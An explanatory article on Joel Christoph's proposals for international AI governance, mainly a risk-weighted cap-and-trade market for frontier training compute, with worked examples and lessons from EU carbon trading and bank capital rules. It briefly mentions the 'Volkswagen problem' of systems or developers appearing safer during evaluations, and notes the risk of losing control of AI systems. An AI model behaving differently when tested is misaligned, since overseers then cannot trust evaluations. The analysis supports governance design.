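# Joel Christoph on international coordination and institutions for AI governance

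## Who Joel Christoph is and what problem he addresses

Joel Christoph is a French-Japanese economist who works on the international governance of artificial intelligence, the agreements, rules and organisations through which states might jointly manage the risks of AI systems built by a few companies in a few countries. According to his World Economic Forum profile, he researches how economic incentives and international coordination can make advanced AI safer and easier to govern. He looks for arrangements under which a company or government serves its own interest by acting safely, so that safety does not depend on goodwill. His most developed proposal, set out in February 2026, is a market in tradable permits for the computing power used in high-stakes training runs.

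### Training and posts

Christoph is a doctoral researcher in economics at the European University Institute, a graduate university in Florence. Salzburg Global, a nonprofit that runs international fellowships, gives his doctoral topic as "incentive-compatible approaches to compute oversight", together with standards and cross-border governance. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI systems. "Incentive-compatible" is a term from mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and works back to the rules that would produce it. A rule is incentive-compatible if the people under it do best by complying honestly. A requirement to file safety reports is not incentive-compatible if nobody checks them, because a developer with a dangerous model gains by leaving the danger out.

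Christoph was a fellow at the School of Government of the Economic Research Institute for ASEAN and East Asia (ERIA) in Jakarta as of 6 March 2026, when Salzburg Global last updated its profile of him. ASEAN is the bloc of Southeast Asian states. ERIA appears to be his current base. Globethics, an ethics foundation that made him a fellow for 2026, says that at ERIA he studies AI and the digital economy as regional public goods.

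His post at Harvard has probably ended. Globethics and others describe him as a current Technology and Human Rights Fellow at the Carr-Ryan Center, the human rights centre of the Harvard Kennedy School. But the center names him among the 2025–26 fellows in its list of commentaries, and its fellowship programme takes a new cohort each academic year. His project there concerned what he calls "algorithmic inevitability", the point at which relying on AI platforms for work, credit or information becomes so advantageous that opting out stops being a real choice. The topic is not closely related to relations between states, but one of the remedies listed in Harvard Kennedy School's profile, targeted support to lower the economic cost of opting out, reflects his background as an economist.

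Earlier he held a summer fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an AI policy research organisation, and a fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. He has also consulted for the World Bank and the International Energy Agency. According to Lawfare's contributor page, he has also done research at PIBBSS, a programme that brings people from other disciplines into AI safety. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists him on an undated page as a winter research fellow studying how the European Union's AI Act may shape standards and compliance outside the Union.

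Christoph has helped start two organisations, 10Billion.org and the Equiano Institute. The Kennedy School describes 10Billion.org as a movement for global public goods. Most of his profiles name him as its founder, though Globethics calls him a co-founder. The Equiano Institute describes itself as a responsible AI research lab for Africa and the Global South, and says it has trained United Nations diplomats and run a fellowship on AI governance and technical alignment. Globethics and a World Economic Forum profile credit Christoph as the institute's co-founder, while the Pulitzer Center's page on Jonas Kgomo lists Kgomo as founder and director. Both accounts can be true if the two men started the institute together and Kgomo leads it. Christoph's 2026 project for Globethics is a policy toolkit on when public services that use AI should face independent review, and what part civil society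 should play in that review.

### The risk, and the institutions he has in mind

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has published a short statement by Christoph on why he cares about "AI existential safety". An existential risk is one that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The statement is undated but lists the European University Institute as his only affiliation, so it probably predates his time at Harvard.

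Christoph writes there that AI could help solve global problems but "poses existential risks if not developed thoughtfully with robust safety considerations". He commits himself to keeping advanced AI under human control and in the service of broadly shared ethical principles. His mention of control suggests he has in mind systems that people can no longer direct or switch off. He gives no argument for this risk in the statement, and does not say how it would come about or how likely he thinks it is. But his case for coordination does not depend on it, because the case requires only that AI could cause some serious harm across borders, such as a large cyberattack.

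He is more specific about institutions. He wants to explore partnerships between governments and companies, and governance that includes other interested groups. His statement lists four things such bodies could do (joint research, standards setting, monitoring and enforcement) but does not assign them to particular bodies. These functions place very different demands on states. Joint research requires money but little loss of sovereignty. Standards bind only those who adopt them, and monitoring requires states to admit outside inspectors. Enforcement means accepting a penalty that someone else imposes, and states rarely agree to it. Nuclear governance shows how far enforcement can lag behind monitoring. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects, but when it finds a violation it reports to the UN Security Council, where any of five states can veto a response. *Domestic frontier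 AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) explores an agency modelled on the IAEA as one of four possible institutions for frontier AI.

Christoph writes that his research with the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, on reforming the Bretton Woods institutions (the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank) heightened his awareness of how hard international cooperation on new technologies would be. He does not name the obstacles, but the Fund's recent history suggests one. A change to members' financial shares, which largely determine their votes, needs 85 percent of the total vote, so the United States, with about 16 percent, can block it alone. In December 2010 the Fund's governors approved a reform that gave emerging economies more weight, but it took effect only in January 2016, after the US Congress had agreed. The reform took five years even though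 the Fund already had a staff, a budget and a settled purpose, all of which a new AI body would lack at the start.

### What there is to govern

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) uses the term similarly, for highly capable general-purpose models that can perform many tasks. A model that was at the frontier two years ago may now be ordinary, so the term is awkward in a law or treaty, which needs something officials can measure.

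Compute is the usual candidate. One can count it in operations, the additions and multiplications that a chip performs, or in chip-hours, the number of chips times the hours they run. If a modern AI chip performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second during training, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold at which California's 2025 law on frontier models begins to apply, would take roughly 70 million chip-hours. That is about a month's work for 100,000 chips, which requires deliberate planning and large facilities.

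Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that compute suits governance because outsiders can detect it, suppliers can withhold it and regulators can count it. Data and algorithms are much harder to track and control because they are so easy to copy. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph (2026) similarly points out that cloud providers already track their customers' use to the hour because they bill for it. He adds that chips, data centres, electricity and water, as well as ideas, now limit the most powerful systems. Later evidence supports this claim at least for chips, as *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, found that chip production had become a binding constraint on the growth of AI compute.

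### Why good intentions fall short

Christoph objects that AI governance currently relies on promises. He notes that over 60 governments now have a national AI strategy and that companies have made voluntary safety pledges by the hundred. But each developer decides largely for itself how much to spend on safety, and most governments have few ways to influence systems that will change how their economies work. Christoph writes that good intentions "have not changed the underlying incentives".

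Economists have a standard account of why that might happen. A global public good is a benefit that no country can be excluded from and that one country can enjoy without leaving less for others. The eradication of smallpox is the textbook case, since every country is free of the disease whether or not it helped pay for the vaccination campaign. Each government is therefore tempted to leave the cost to others. Preventing an AI catastrophe would also be a global public good, and so would a freely published method for detecting dangerous behaviour in a model.

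Not all AI safety work fits the label "public good". A company can keep a safety technique to itself, and it has reason enough to pay for the technique if a more reliable product sells better. The worry about underinvestment applies to safety work that mostly benefits other people. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) treats whether and how the framework helps as an open question, and looks to climate change, nuclear safety and global health for lessons.

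A simple numerical example, which is not Christoph's own model, illustrates the temptation. Two countries, A and B, each decide whether to invest in AI safety. Investing costs a country 3. Each investment lowers the risk for both countries, a benefit worth 2 to each. The first number in each cell is A's net gain, and the second is B's.

| | B invests | B does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| **A invests** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
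| **A does not invest** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B invests, A gets 1 by investing and 2 by holding back. If B does not, A gets −1 by investing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by holding back whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 0, although each would get 1 if both invested. This can happen even when neither government is reckless or ill-informed. An investment costs 3 and yields 4 in total, but the country that makes it receives only 2. With more countries, the investing country's share of the total benefit is even smaller. In general, if investing costs *c* and gives each of *n* countries a benefit *b*, the problem arises whenever *b* < *c* < *nb*.

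An economist's first thought is to change the payoffs by charging countries that hold back. Any charge above 1 makes investing the better choice in both columns. A regulator can levy such a charge on companies within a country, but nobody can levy one on countries unless they have first agreed to let someone do it. Each country would also like the others to do the work of setting up and policing that agreement.

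Repeating the choice can also help. Suppose the countries face it every year, and each invests only as long as the other has done so. Holding back now brings 2 once and nothing afterwards, while cooperation brings 1 every year. If a country values next year's gain at a fraction *d* of this year's, steady cooperation is worth 1/(1 − *d*), which is at least 2 once *d* reaches one half. Governments that are only moderately patient would then cooperate without any outside authority. But each must be able to see what the other did and must expect the game to continue. A government has little reason to be patient if it believes that the first country to build some decisive system will not need to bargain again.

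How much this matters depends on how safety efforts combine. In the table, each investment helps by itself. Suppose instead that a single careless developer anywhere can cause the disaster, so that the benefit, now worth 4 to each country, arrives only if both invest. A country that invests alone then loses 3. If its partner invests, a country gets 1 by investing too and 0 by holding back, so it gains nothing by free-riding. Fear that the other will not invest is now the obstacle, and credible information does more than money to remove it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board makes an argument that fits this second case, that trusted and confidential ways to verify claims about frontier AI could ease tension between states and lower the risk of an arms race. AI risk probably has some of both structures, which is a reason to want the monitoring on Christoph's list as well as the incentives.

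The example of two equal countries also makes the world look more equal than it is. Most states train no frontier models and have no such investment to make or withhold, though they would share in the damage. An arrangement between the leading few could solve the problem in the table and still leave all other states without a say.

### What he has published on it

Christoph's public writing on these questions is recent and mostly short. The main text is his February 2026 article on carbon markets for the World Economic Forum's website. It carries a note that the views are his alone. His statement for the Future of Life Institute is a few paragraphs about his interests. "The Privacy Budget We Never Agreed To", from his year at Harvard, is one of the Carr-Ryan Center's pieces on privacy and data protection.

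Globethics lists Lawfare, Tech Policy Press and *Information Polity* among the outlets that have published Christoph's work. The first two publish policy analysis for general readers, while *Information Polity* is an academic journal on government and information technology. Tech Policy Press gives his research interests as compute governance, mechanism design for AI oversight and international cooperation frameworks.

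The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, lists three longer reports under his name on a different subject. They come from a NATO-funded project on how the alliance and its four Indo-Pacific partners (Australia, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea) might prevent crises together. They cover escalation across the two regions, cooperation through institutions and cooperation between individual states. This research is useful training for thinking about AI agreements, but it is not evidence for a permit market.

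The doctoral work may eventually provide a formal treatment of compute oversight. For now, the proposal rests on the February article, which is under a thousand words long. The article describes the mechanism in three paragraphs, with no equations and no figures for the total limit on compute or the price of a permit.

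## How tradable compute permits would work

Christoph proposes a cap-and-trade system for the compute used in high-stakes training runs. Under cap-and-trade, a regulator limits the total quantity of something, issues permits for that quantity and lets holders trade them. The European Union has done this for carbon emissions since 2005. Christoph adds a requirement that developers who pose more risk hold more permits for the same amount of compute.

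### The design

Christoph chooses compute because a regulator can measure it. He argues that rules about a model's content or capabilities involve "subjective judgements", whereas an inspector can verify compute much as one can measure carbon at a smokestack. Large-scale computing is also hard to hide because it uses so much electricity. Christoph cites an International Energy Agency estimate that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and could pass 945 by 2030, about as much as Japan uses.

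The regulator would first decide which training runs count as high-stakes. Christoph would use "compute thresholds and related signals of capability", but he specifies neither. A US executive order of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which was more than any developer had used by then (CNAS, 2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act put extra duties on models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which at the time meant three or four systems. MINT Research (2026), which tracks AI policy, describes a proposed US regime that would set the threshold at $100 million of training compute at prevailing cloud prices, and only for companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from the technology. As chips get cheaper, larger training runs would fall below a fixed dollar threshold, because the same sum buys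 more operations.

Next the regulator caps the total compute for covered runs in a given period. Developers obtain permits measured in units of compute, apparently at auction, since Christoph expects auctions to raise revenue. They can then trade the permits, which he expects to move scarce compute to its "highest-value uses". A permit only authorizes the use of compute, so its holder still has to buy or rent the chips. By contrast, *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) calls for a market in which compute itself would trade as a commodity like oil.

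The risk multiplier raises or lowers the number of permits each developer needs per unit of compute. Independent evaluations inform the multiplier, and developers with stronger safeguards and lower misuse risk need fewer permits. This is the part of the design that rewards safety. A flat price on compute might not, because it would also make safety research, which uses compute, more expensive.

Christoph would enforce the permits with random audits and escalating penalties, rather than have the regulator watch every run in real time. The aim is "to make compliance cheaper than evasion". His 2026 project for Globethics applies the same idea to public agencies and their suppliers.

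### A worked example

Put as a formula, Christoph's description amounts to this:

permits needed = risk multiplier × compute used

This example is a reconstruction with invented numbers. A regulator issues 80 permits for the year, and they trade at $2 million each. Firms A and B each plan to use 40 units of compute. A has strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.75, while B has weak safeguards and a multiplier of 1.5.

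| | Compute | Multiplier | Permits needed | Permit cost per unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm A** | 40 | 0.75 | 30 | $1.5 million |
| **Firm B** | 40 | 1.5 | 60 | $3 million |
| **Total** | 80 | | 90 | |

Together the firms need 90 permits, but only 80 exist. Suppose each starts with 40. A has 10 to spare and sells them to B for $20 million, so A earns money from its safeguards. B now holds 50 permits, 10 fewer than it needs.

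B can close the gap by cutting its compute by about 6.7 units, since each unit takes 1.5 permits. Or it can keep all 40 units and improve its safeguards until its multiplier falls to 1.25, because 1.25 × 40 = 50. That improvement saves B $20 million in permits at the going price. B might also try to buy 10 more permits from A, but A would have to cut its compute by 13.3 units to free them, twice as much as B would have to cut its own. B will outbid A only if a unit of compute is worth more than twice as much to B as to A.

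To estimate the effect on a real developer, suppose one unit of compute is 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or about 7 million chip-hours at the chip speed assumed earlier. If a chip-hour rents for $2, a unit costs $14 million. Permits then add about 11 percent to A's costs and 21 percent to B's. A company would notice these increases, but they probably wouldn't stop one that believes it is in a race.

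A firm that lowers its multiplier saves the permit price times its compute times the drop in the multiplier. A small developer using 4 units would save only $2 million from the improvement that saves B $20 million, though the work might cost it nearly as much as it would cost B. The incentive is therefore strongest for the largest developers, which is arguably where it should be, but this also gives them an advantage over smaller rivals. The incentive disappears if the cap is too loose. With 100 permits on offer and demand for only 90, a permit would be worth almost nothing and B would have no financial reason to improve.

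### Audits and penalties

B could instead hide some of its compute and not buy the last 10 permits, saving $20 million. Suppose B faces a 10 percent chance of an audit, and an audit always finds the shortfall. B then expects to pay a tenth of the penalty, so the penalty must exceed $200 million to deter it. In general, the penalty must exceed the saving divided by the probability of detection. If audits find hidden compute only half the time, the threshold doubles to $400 million. If the regulator audits half of all firms and misses nothing, the threshold falls to $40 million.

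Two hundred million dollars is a lot by the standard of current proposals. Under the US regime that MINT Research describes, penalties could reach $2 million a day in ordinary cases, so a violation would have to last 100 days to cost as much.

Escalating penalties can also fail to deter a first offence if they start low. Suppose the first penalty is $100 million and later ones are ruinous. With a 10 percent chance of an audit each year, the first audit comes on average in the tenth year, by which time B has saved $200 million. If B pays the penalty and complies from then on, it still gains $100 million. The regulator could prevent this by charging for every past year's missing permits, but only if reliable records go back that far.

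When developers rent their compute, cloud providers already have most of the information needed for such records. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes how providers can use this non-confidential information to tell whether a workload is large-scale training or inference (running a finished model) and how much compute it uses. This partly answers one of Christoph's worries, that the monitoring could become a tool for government surveillance of private innovation, because an auditor who needs only the type and size of a workload does not need to see the code or the data.

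A developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider to vouch for it, so inspectors would have to visit. IAPS's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* proposes a method for AI chips sold abroad that would also work here. Inspectors would arrive at the data centre unannounced, check that the number of servers matches expectations and pick a few at random for closer inspection. This would establish how many chips there are, but not how they had been used. For that, an article in War on the Rocks suggests that an agreement could compel data centres to produce usage logs, and that chips could eventually attest to their own use cryptographically. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classified 20 hardware mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement, and observed that engineers have largely not examined the ones that appear in policy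 proposals.

### Who regulates, and who sets the multiplier

Christoph does not say whether his "regulator" is national or international. In a related compute-based scheme described by Belfield, national regulators could require risk assessments, approve runs in advance and collect usage reports from data centres, and an International AI Agency would monitor and harmonise their work.

Current US policy leans against permits. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points to a clause in the executive order of 2 June 2026 stating that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for developing or releasing AI models. A permit market would therefore need another legal basis, most likely an act of Congress. In August 2026 a Lawfare podcast discussed reports that the White House was reviewing an AI regulator modelled on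 FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Such a body could plausibly run audits, but governments rarely let a private body make a decision as large as how much compute an entire industry may use.

The multiplier is a harder problem than the choice of regulator. Christoph prefers compute to capabilities because compute can be counted without subjective judgement, but the permit requirement is compute times the multiplier, which depends on judgement. A 20 percent error in the multiplier changes the number of permits B needs as much as a 20 percent error in its compute. Meters can keep the error in compute small, but nobody knows how large the error in a risk score would be.

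The available evidence suggests it would be large. Bailey (2026), in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, concludes that the United States has no reliable way to measure frontier AI risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits in a blueprint for federal AI rules depend on methods that do not yet exist.

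MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a recent audit of Google's Gemini models. The auditing organisation AVERI did not want Google to see its test questions, and Google did not want AVERI to see its model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. So the encrypted questions and the weights went into a sealed computing environment, after both sides had approved the code that would run there. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. This largely solves the confidentiality problem, but AVERI gave Google a confidential, mostly qualitative report, and nobody published a safety score. Firms that trade permits based on their multipliers would want a number that they could compare with a rival's and challenge.

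They would certainly challenge it, since B's drop from 1.5 to 1.25 is worth $20 million a year. They would also have reason to look safer than they are. An earlier Lawfare podcast called this the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines detected emissions tests and ran cleaner during them. How easily a firm can do this depends partly on who does the testing. A private auditor that depends on developers for business may go easy on them, while a public agency may lack the staff and access to do the work well. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) drew on nine auditing regimes in other industries to work out when governments should evaluate advanced AI themselves and when to leave it to private auditors. Christoph requires only that the evaluations be independent.

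Timing is another difficulty, because a developer needs permits before or during a training run, but evaluators can't test the model until it exists. The regulator would have to base the initial multiplier on the developer's safeguards and previous models. It could correct the multiplier after testing and make the developer buy any missing permits. If B trained with a multiplier of 1.25 and tests of its new model raised that to 1.5, B would owe 10 more permits for compute it had already used.

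Which risks the evaluators score also matters. Christoph mentions misuse, security and deployment safeguards, but not the danger that people lose control of a system, although keeping advanced AI under human control is central to his earlier statement on existential safety. A multiplier based on misuse alone could reward a company for keeping its model from customers while it trains a system it does not know how to control.

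### What the cap limits

Christoph describes an aggregate cap on "the compute available" for high-stakes runs, which sounds like a cap on raw compute. But permits are risk-weighted, so a fixed number of them limits risk-weighted compute. In the example, A and B together use 80 units of raw compute, which is exactly the cap, but they need 90 permits, so they comply only if the cap applies to raw compute.

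If the cap applies to weighted compute, total compute can grow as multipliers fall. With 80 permits, firms that all have a multiplier of 1.5 can use 53 units of compute in total, rising to 80 at a multiplier of 1.0 and 107 at 0.75. That is fine if each unit of compute at 0.75 is really half as risky as one at 1.5. But if firms have only learned to pass the evaluations, the scheme has allowed twice as much equally dangerous compute.

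A cap on raw compute avoids this, but then the regulator cannot simply issue a fixed number of permits. One solution is to rescale the multipliers so that their average, weighted by compute, is always 1. A's 0.75 and B's 1.5 become 0.67 and 1.33, and the firms need 27 and 53 permits, for a total of 80. But each firm's multiplier then depends on everyone else's, so a firm that improves at the same rate as its rivals gains nothing, and it has a reason to keep its safety methods to itself. This is a serious drawback because safety research is partly a public good. The weighted cap is probably the better choice if the regulator lowers it when scores improve faster than safety does.

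### Ways around the cap

The simplest way to avoid buying permits is to keep each run below the threshold. If only runs of more than 10 units needed permits, B could split a 12-unit job into two of 6 and save $36 million at its multiplier of 1.5. Christoph acknowledges this problem and replies that financial regulators already manage similar ones. In 2023, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* proposed that cloud companies cooperate with one another and with government to limit evasion, which would help catch a customer that spreads one job over several clouds. The regulator could also remove much of the incentive to split runs by giving each developer its first 10 units free and charging only for compute above that. B would then pay $6 million for permits for its 12-unit job, and splitting the job would save nothing unless B could pass itself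 off as two companies.

Disputes over what to count may cause more trouble than outright evasion. The rules would have to settle, for example, whether to count failed runs and compute spent on generating practice problems for the model to train on. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that such ambiguities create loopholes, and that poor accounting rules can discourage responsible risk mitigation. If a developer needs permits for the compute it spends on safety work, for instance, it has a reason to do less of it. Exempting safety work would remove that disincentive but open another loophole because, as Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research and can itself advance capability.

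Efficiency gains weaken the cap even if every firm is honest. A factory that makes steel with less carbon does less harm to the atmosphere, but a developer that trains an equally capable model with half the compute needs half as many permits for a model that is just as dangerous. If efficiency doubled every year, a regulator that wanted to hold capability steady would have to cut the cap from 80 permits to 40 and then to 20, against the wishes of every firm that holds them. The know-your-customer proposal calls for regular reassessment of thresholds for this reason. Christoph does not directly address this problem, and although his "related signals of capability" could bring an efficient run under the scheme, the run would not need more permits unless the multiplier also rose.

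### Whether training compute still tracks capability

All this assumes that training compute is some indication of what a model can do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* takes the common view that training compute corresponds to performance, with occasional surprising leaps. This is still a reasonable rule when the differences in compute are large. Someone with a thousandth of a leading developer's compute is unlikely to train a frontier model.

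The relation between training compute and capability has become looser over the smaller differences between leading developers. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model, because it had concentrated on improving the model after its initial training. A permit scheme that year would therefore have charged OpenAI less for the better model, though Epoch AI expected the next generation to use more compute again. Outsiders also find the relation hard to measure because, as Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* points out, companies now disclose very little about how they develop their models. Under a permit scheme, a regulator that collected compute records and evaluation results for every covered run could check the relation and adjust its thresholds.

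The compute that developers use after training is a bigger gap. A model can solve harder problems if it runs for longer on each one, and a company can run many copies of it at once. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that capabilities and risks increasingly come from the compute used to run models and from "scaffolding", the software and tools built around them, so rules based on training compute may soon be outdated. Developers can also move chips between uses. Gan quotes Anthropic describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. Gan also reports, from the 2026 accounts of one leading lab, that at least 73 percent of its compute spending did not go to serving paying customers. Only part of that would go to training runs above a threshold. The rest would go to uses that need no permits but also speed up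 progress, such as small experiments and models that help with research inside the company.

A regulator could extend permits to inference. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose their own scheme to save energy and help smaller companies and academics compete. According to a summary by Paper Notes, it caps only inference and gives companies free allowances based on their computing output and an industry benchmark for energy use. It has no risk multiplier. *Resourced Authority* (2026) notes that a deployed AI agent's compute is metered down to its runtime and tool use, and proposes a signed licence that lets the agent use compute only to the extent that the people it affects have agreed. But that mechanism is for agents whose mistakes are reversible, so it would not cover the catastrophes that most worry Christoph. Charging for all inference would also tax much harmless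 use, such as translation and homework help, to reach a small amount of dangerous use.

Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm" and sees permits as one layer among several, alongside evaluations, incident reporting and rules for particular applications. That is a fair answer on inference, where rules about use may work better than a price on compute.

An aggregate cap limits the total compute developers use but not the size of any one training run, so a single firm could buy most of the permits and use them for one enormous run. If the danger comes mainly from the most capable model in the world, trading could increase it by moving compute to whoever wants to build the largest system. The essay *Keep the Future Human* instead proposes a hard limit on the computation that goes into any one neural network, which developers could not exceed by buying permits. The two could work together,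 with a ceiling on each run to limit the worst case and permits below it to make safety profitable.

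## What carbon markets and bank capital rules show

Christoph supports the permit scheme with two precedents, the EU's carbon market and the capital rules for banks. He concludes from them that "imperfect pricing still outperforms no pricing at all". The carbon market's record largely supports this conclusion, although the market took a long time to work. The banking record supports it less, because it suggests that a price finely adjusted for risk may work worse than a cruder one.

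### The carbon market's slow start

The EU Emissions Trading System began in 2005 with a three-year trial. Governments gave companies almost all their allowances, each covering one tonne of carbon dioxide, for free. Nobody had reliable data on companies' emissions, so officials based the caps on estimates and issued more allowances than companies needed. According to the European Commission, the price fell to zero in 2007. Spare allowances became worthless because companies could not carry them over into the next period.

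For 2008 to 2012 the EU set a lower cap, this time based on verified emissions. The financial crisis reduced emissions by more than officials had expected. Companies could also buy international credits for about 1.4 billion tonnes, and the resulting surplus kept the price low throughout the period. In 2013 a single EU cap replaced the national ones, and auctions became the normal way to issue allowances. The EU later added a reserve that takes allowances off the market when there are too many. In 2023 it tightened the cap again, aiming for emissions 62 percent below the 2005 level by 2030.

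A compute regulator would start with a similar lack of data. It could avoid the EU's first mistake by collecting compute records for a year before setting a cap, but permits would probably soon run short. Bornstein and Bedi cite an estimate that the energy used to train frontier models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2020. If demand for permits grew at that rate, it would exceed a cap set 20 percent above current demand in under three months. After a year, developers would want twice as many permits as existed, and they would press the regulator to issue more.

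EU companies can now save spare allowances for later years, which helps support the price. Saving them does little harm, because a tonne emitted next year does about as much damage as a tonne emitted today. But a developer that saved compute permits for five years could use them all on one enormous training run. Compute permits should therefore expire, even though this makes a price collapse like the one in 2007 more likely.

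The EU also checks compliance more thoroughly than Christoph proposes. Every company must report its emissions each year and hand in enough allowances to cover them, and since 2008 the fine has been €100 for each missing tonne. If companies faced a one-in-ten chance of an audit, as in the earlier example, that fine would deter evasion only while allowances cost less than about €10. In recent years they have cost several times that.

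Christoph acknowledges that carbon markets took years to calibrate. He also writes that AI governance has a window of two to three years before the rules become fixed for a generation. The EU took eight years to move its carbon market from a trial to a single cap with auctions, even though it already had a parliament, a civil service and courts.

### How much of the fall the market caused

Christoph writes that emissions covered by the EU system have fallen by roughly 47 percent, which is correct for power and industrial plants between 2005 and 2023. The fall had reached 50 percent by the end of 2024, according to the European Commission's *Chapter 2*, on the system's results, so his figure was slightly out of date when he published it in February 2026.

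The figure also depends heavily on the year. S&P Global (2024) reported that covered emissions fell by 15.5 percent in 2023, the steepest drop since the market opened. The total fall through 2022 was therefore only about 37 percent. The Commission attributed most of the 2023 drop to the power sector, where wind and solar displaced coal and gas. Governments had subsidised wind and solar separately, so the carbon price was not the only cause.

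To isolate the market's effect, Anton Bogachev and Frank Venmans compared covered sites with similar-sized sites in the same sector and country that fell below the threshold for inclusion. Their results, published in July by the Grantham Research Institute (2026) at the London School of Economics, show that the market reduced emissions by 12 percent in 2008–2012, 18 percent in 2013–2020 and 41 percent in 2021–2023.

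The researchers' estimate for 2021–2023 is surprisingly large, at about 800 million tonnes a year. It implies that without the system the plants would have emitted nearly 2 billion tonnes a year, about as much as in 2005. The market would account for almost the entire fall since 2005, and subsidies and cheaper solar panels for little of it. Some production may have moved from covered sites to small uncovered ones, which would exaggerate the difference between them. But the sample contains too few large plants, where the effect was stronger, so the true effect could be even larger.

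The 12 percent is the most relevant result for Christoph because the market achieved it while a surplus held the price down. Even a badly designed carbon price was better than no carbon price, at least from 2008. The higher figures for later years suggest that tighter caps mattered too.

### How banks lowered their own risk weights

Capital rules require a bank to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money and similar sources, which absorb losses before depositors lose anything. A risk weight scales this requirement for each type of loan, much as Christoph's multiplier scales the permit requirement:

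capital needed = minimum ratio × risk weight × amount lent

The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) gives a minimum ratio of 6 percent for the main category of capital. The Committee is a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international banking standards. A bank that has lent €100 billion to companies needs €6 billion of this capital if the loans have a risk weight of 100 percent, and €3 billion if the risk weight is 50 percent.

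From 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate the risks that determine these weights, subject to a supervisor's approval. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied Germany, where supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time. Two banks lending to the same company might therefore both estimate its chance of defaulting within a year, while only one bank's estimate determined the capital requirement for its loan.

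Banks' estimates of default risk were 22 to 29 percent lower when they determined capital requirements, which reduced those requirements by 12.5 to 17.5 percent. Yet the banks charged similar or higher interest on those loans, which suggests that they knew about the risk. Banks that were short of capital, and so had the most to gain from low estimates, reported lower ones than other banks did for the same companies. If the rules had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed 76 percent more capital for the loans they assessed with their own models.

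Estimates of a loan's risk did not change significantly when it moved to the new rules, so the banks do not seem to have simply marked down the risk of existing borrowers. The errors were worse for loans made after the reform. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. An AI developer could similarly focus on the safeguards that evaluators score and neglect the rest, without falsifying any tests.

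Independent evaluators inform Christoph's multiplier, which is an advantage over the bank capital rules, under which banks built their own models. But German supervisors had to approve those models and still missed the problem. Many banks had more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters. Companies also default every year, so Behn and colleagues could compare the banks' estimates with what happened. Evaluators of AI systems could not check their estimates this way for a catastrophe that has not occurred.

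The Basel Committee accepts that models cannot reliably estimate the risk of assets that rarely default, and it stopped banks from using their own models for some types of asset. By the same reasoning, a regulator should sort AI developers into a few broad bands using simple criteria, such as how well they protect their AI models from theft, rather than try to calculate a precise multiplier for catastrophic risk.

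This also limits what the banking precedent can show. German banks already faced flat capital charges for broad categories of loan before 2007, so Behn and colleagues compared finely graded charges with coarse ones. Their results therefore do not test Christoph's claim that an imperfect price beats no price. They did not weigh the reform's overall costs and benefits either, but they found that new loans under the banks' models were at least as risky as loans under the standard rules and needed much less capital. The reform also favoured large banks, the only ones that could afford the models, and their lending grew by about 9 percent relative to that of other banks.

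### A floor for the multiplier

The Basel Committee's main answer in 2017 was a floor that stops a bank's own models from reducing its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of what the standard weights would give. If the standard weight in the example is 100 percent and the bank's model gives 50 percent, the bank must now hold €4.35 billion of capital instead of €3 billion.

A compute regulator could do the same. Suppose simple public criteria give every developer a multiplier of 1.5, and a favourable evaluation lowers Firm A's to 0.75, as in the earlier example. A floor of 72.5 percent would hold A's multiplier at about 1.09. A would then need 43.5 permits for its 40 units of compute, compared with 30 without the floor and 60 without the evaluation. The floor limits the damage if A's score is wrong, but it also removes nearly half of A's reward if the score is right.

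Banks must also hold capital equal to at least 3 percent of their total exposures, whatever the risk weights. The equivalent for AI would be a cap on raw compute alongside the risk-weighted cap.

### Law and informal agreement

The two precedents are very different international institutions. The EU system rests on a directive, a law that binds every member state and that courts can enforce. According to the European Commission's overview, *The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*, the system also covers Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, has been linked to the Swiss market since 2020, and has raised more than €270 billion since 2013. Most of this goes to national budgets.

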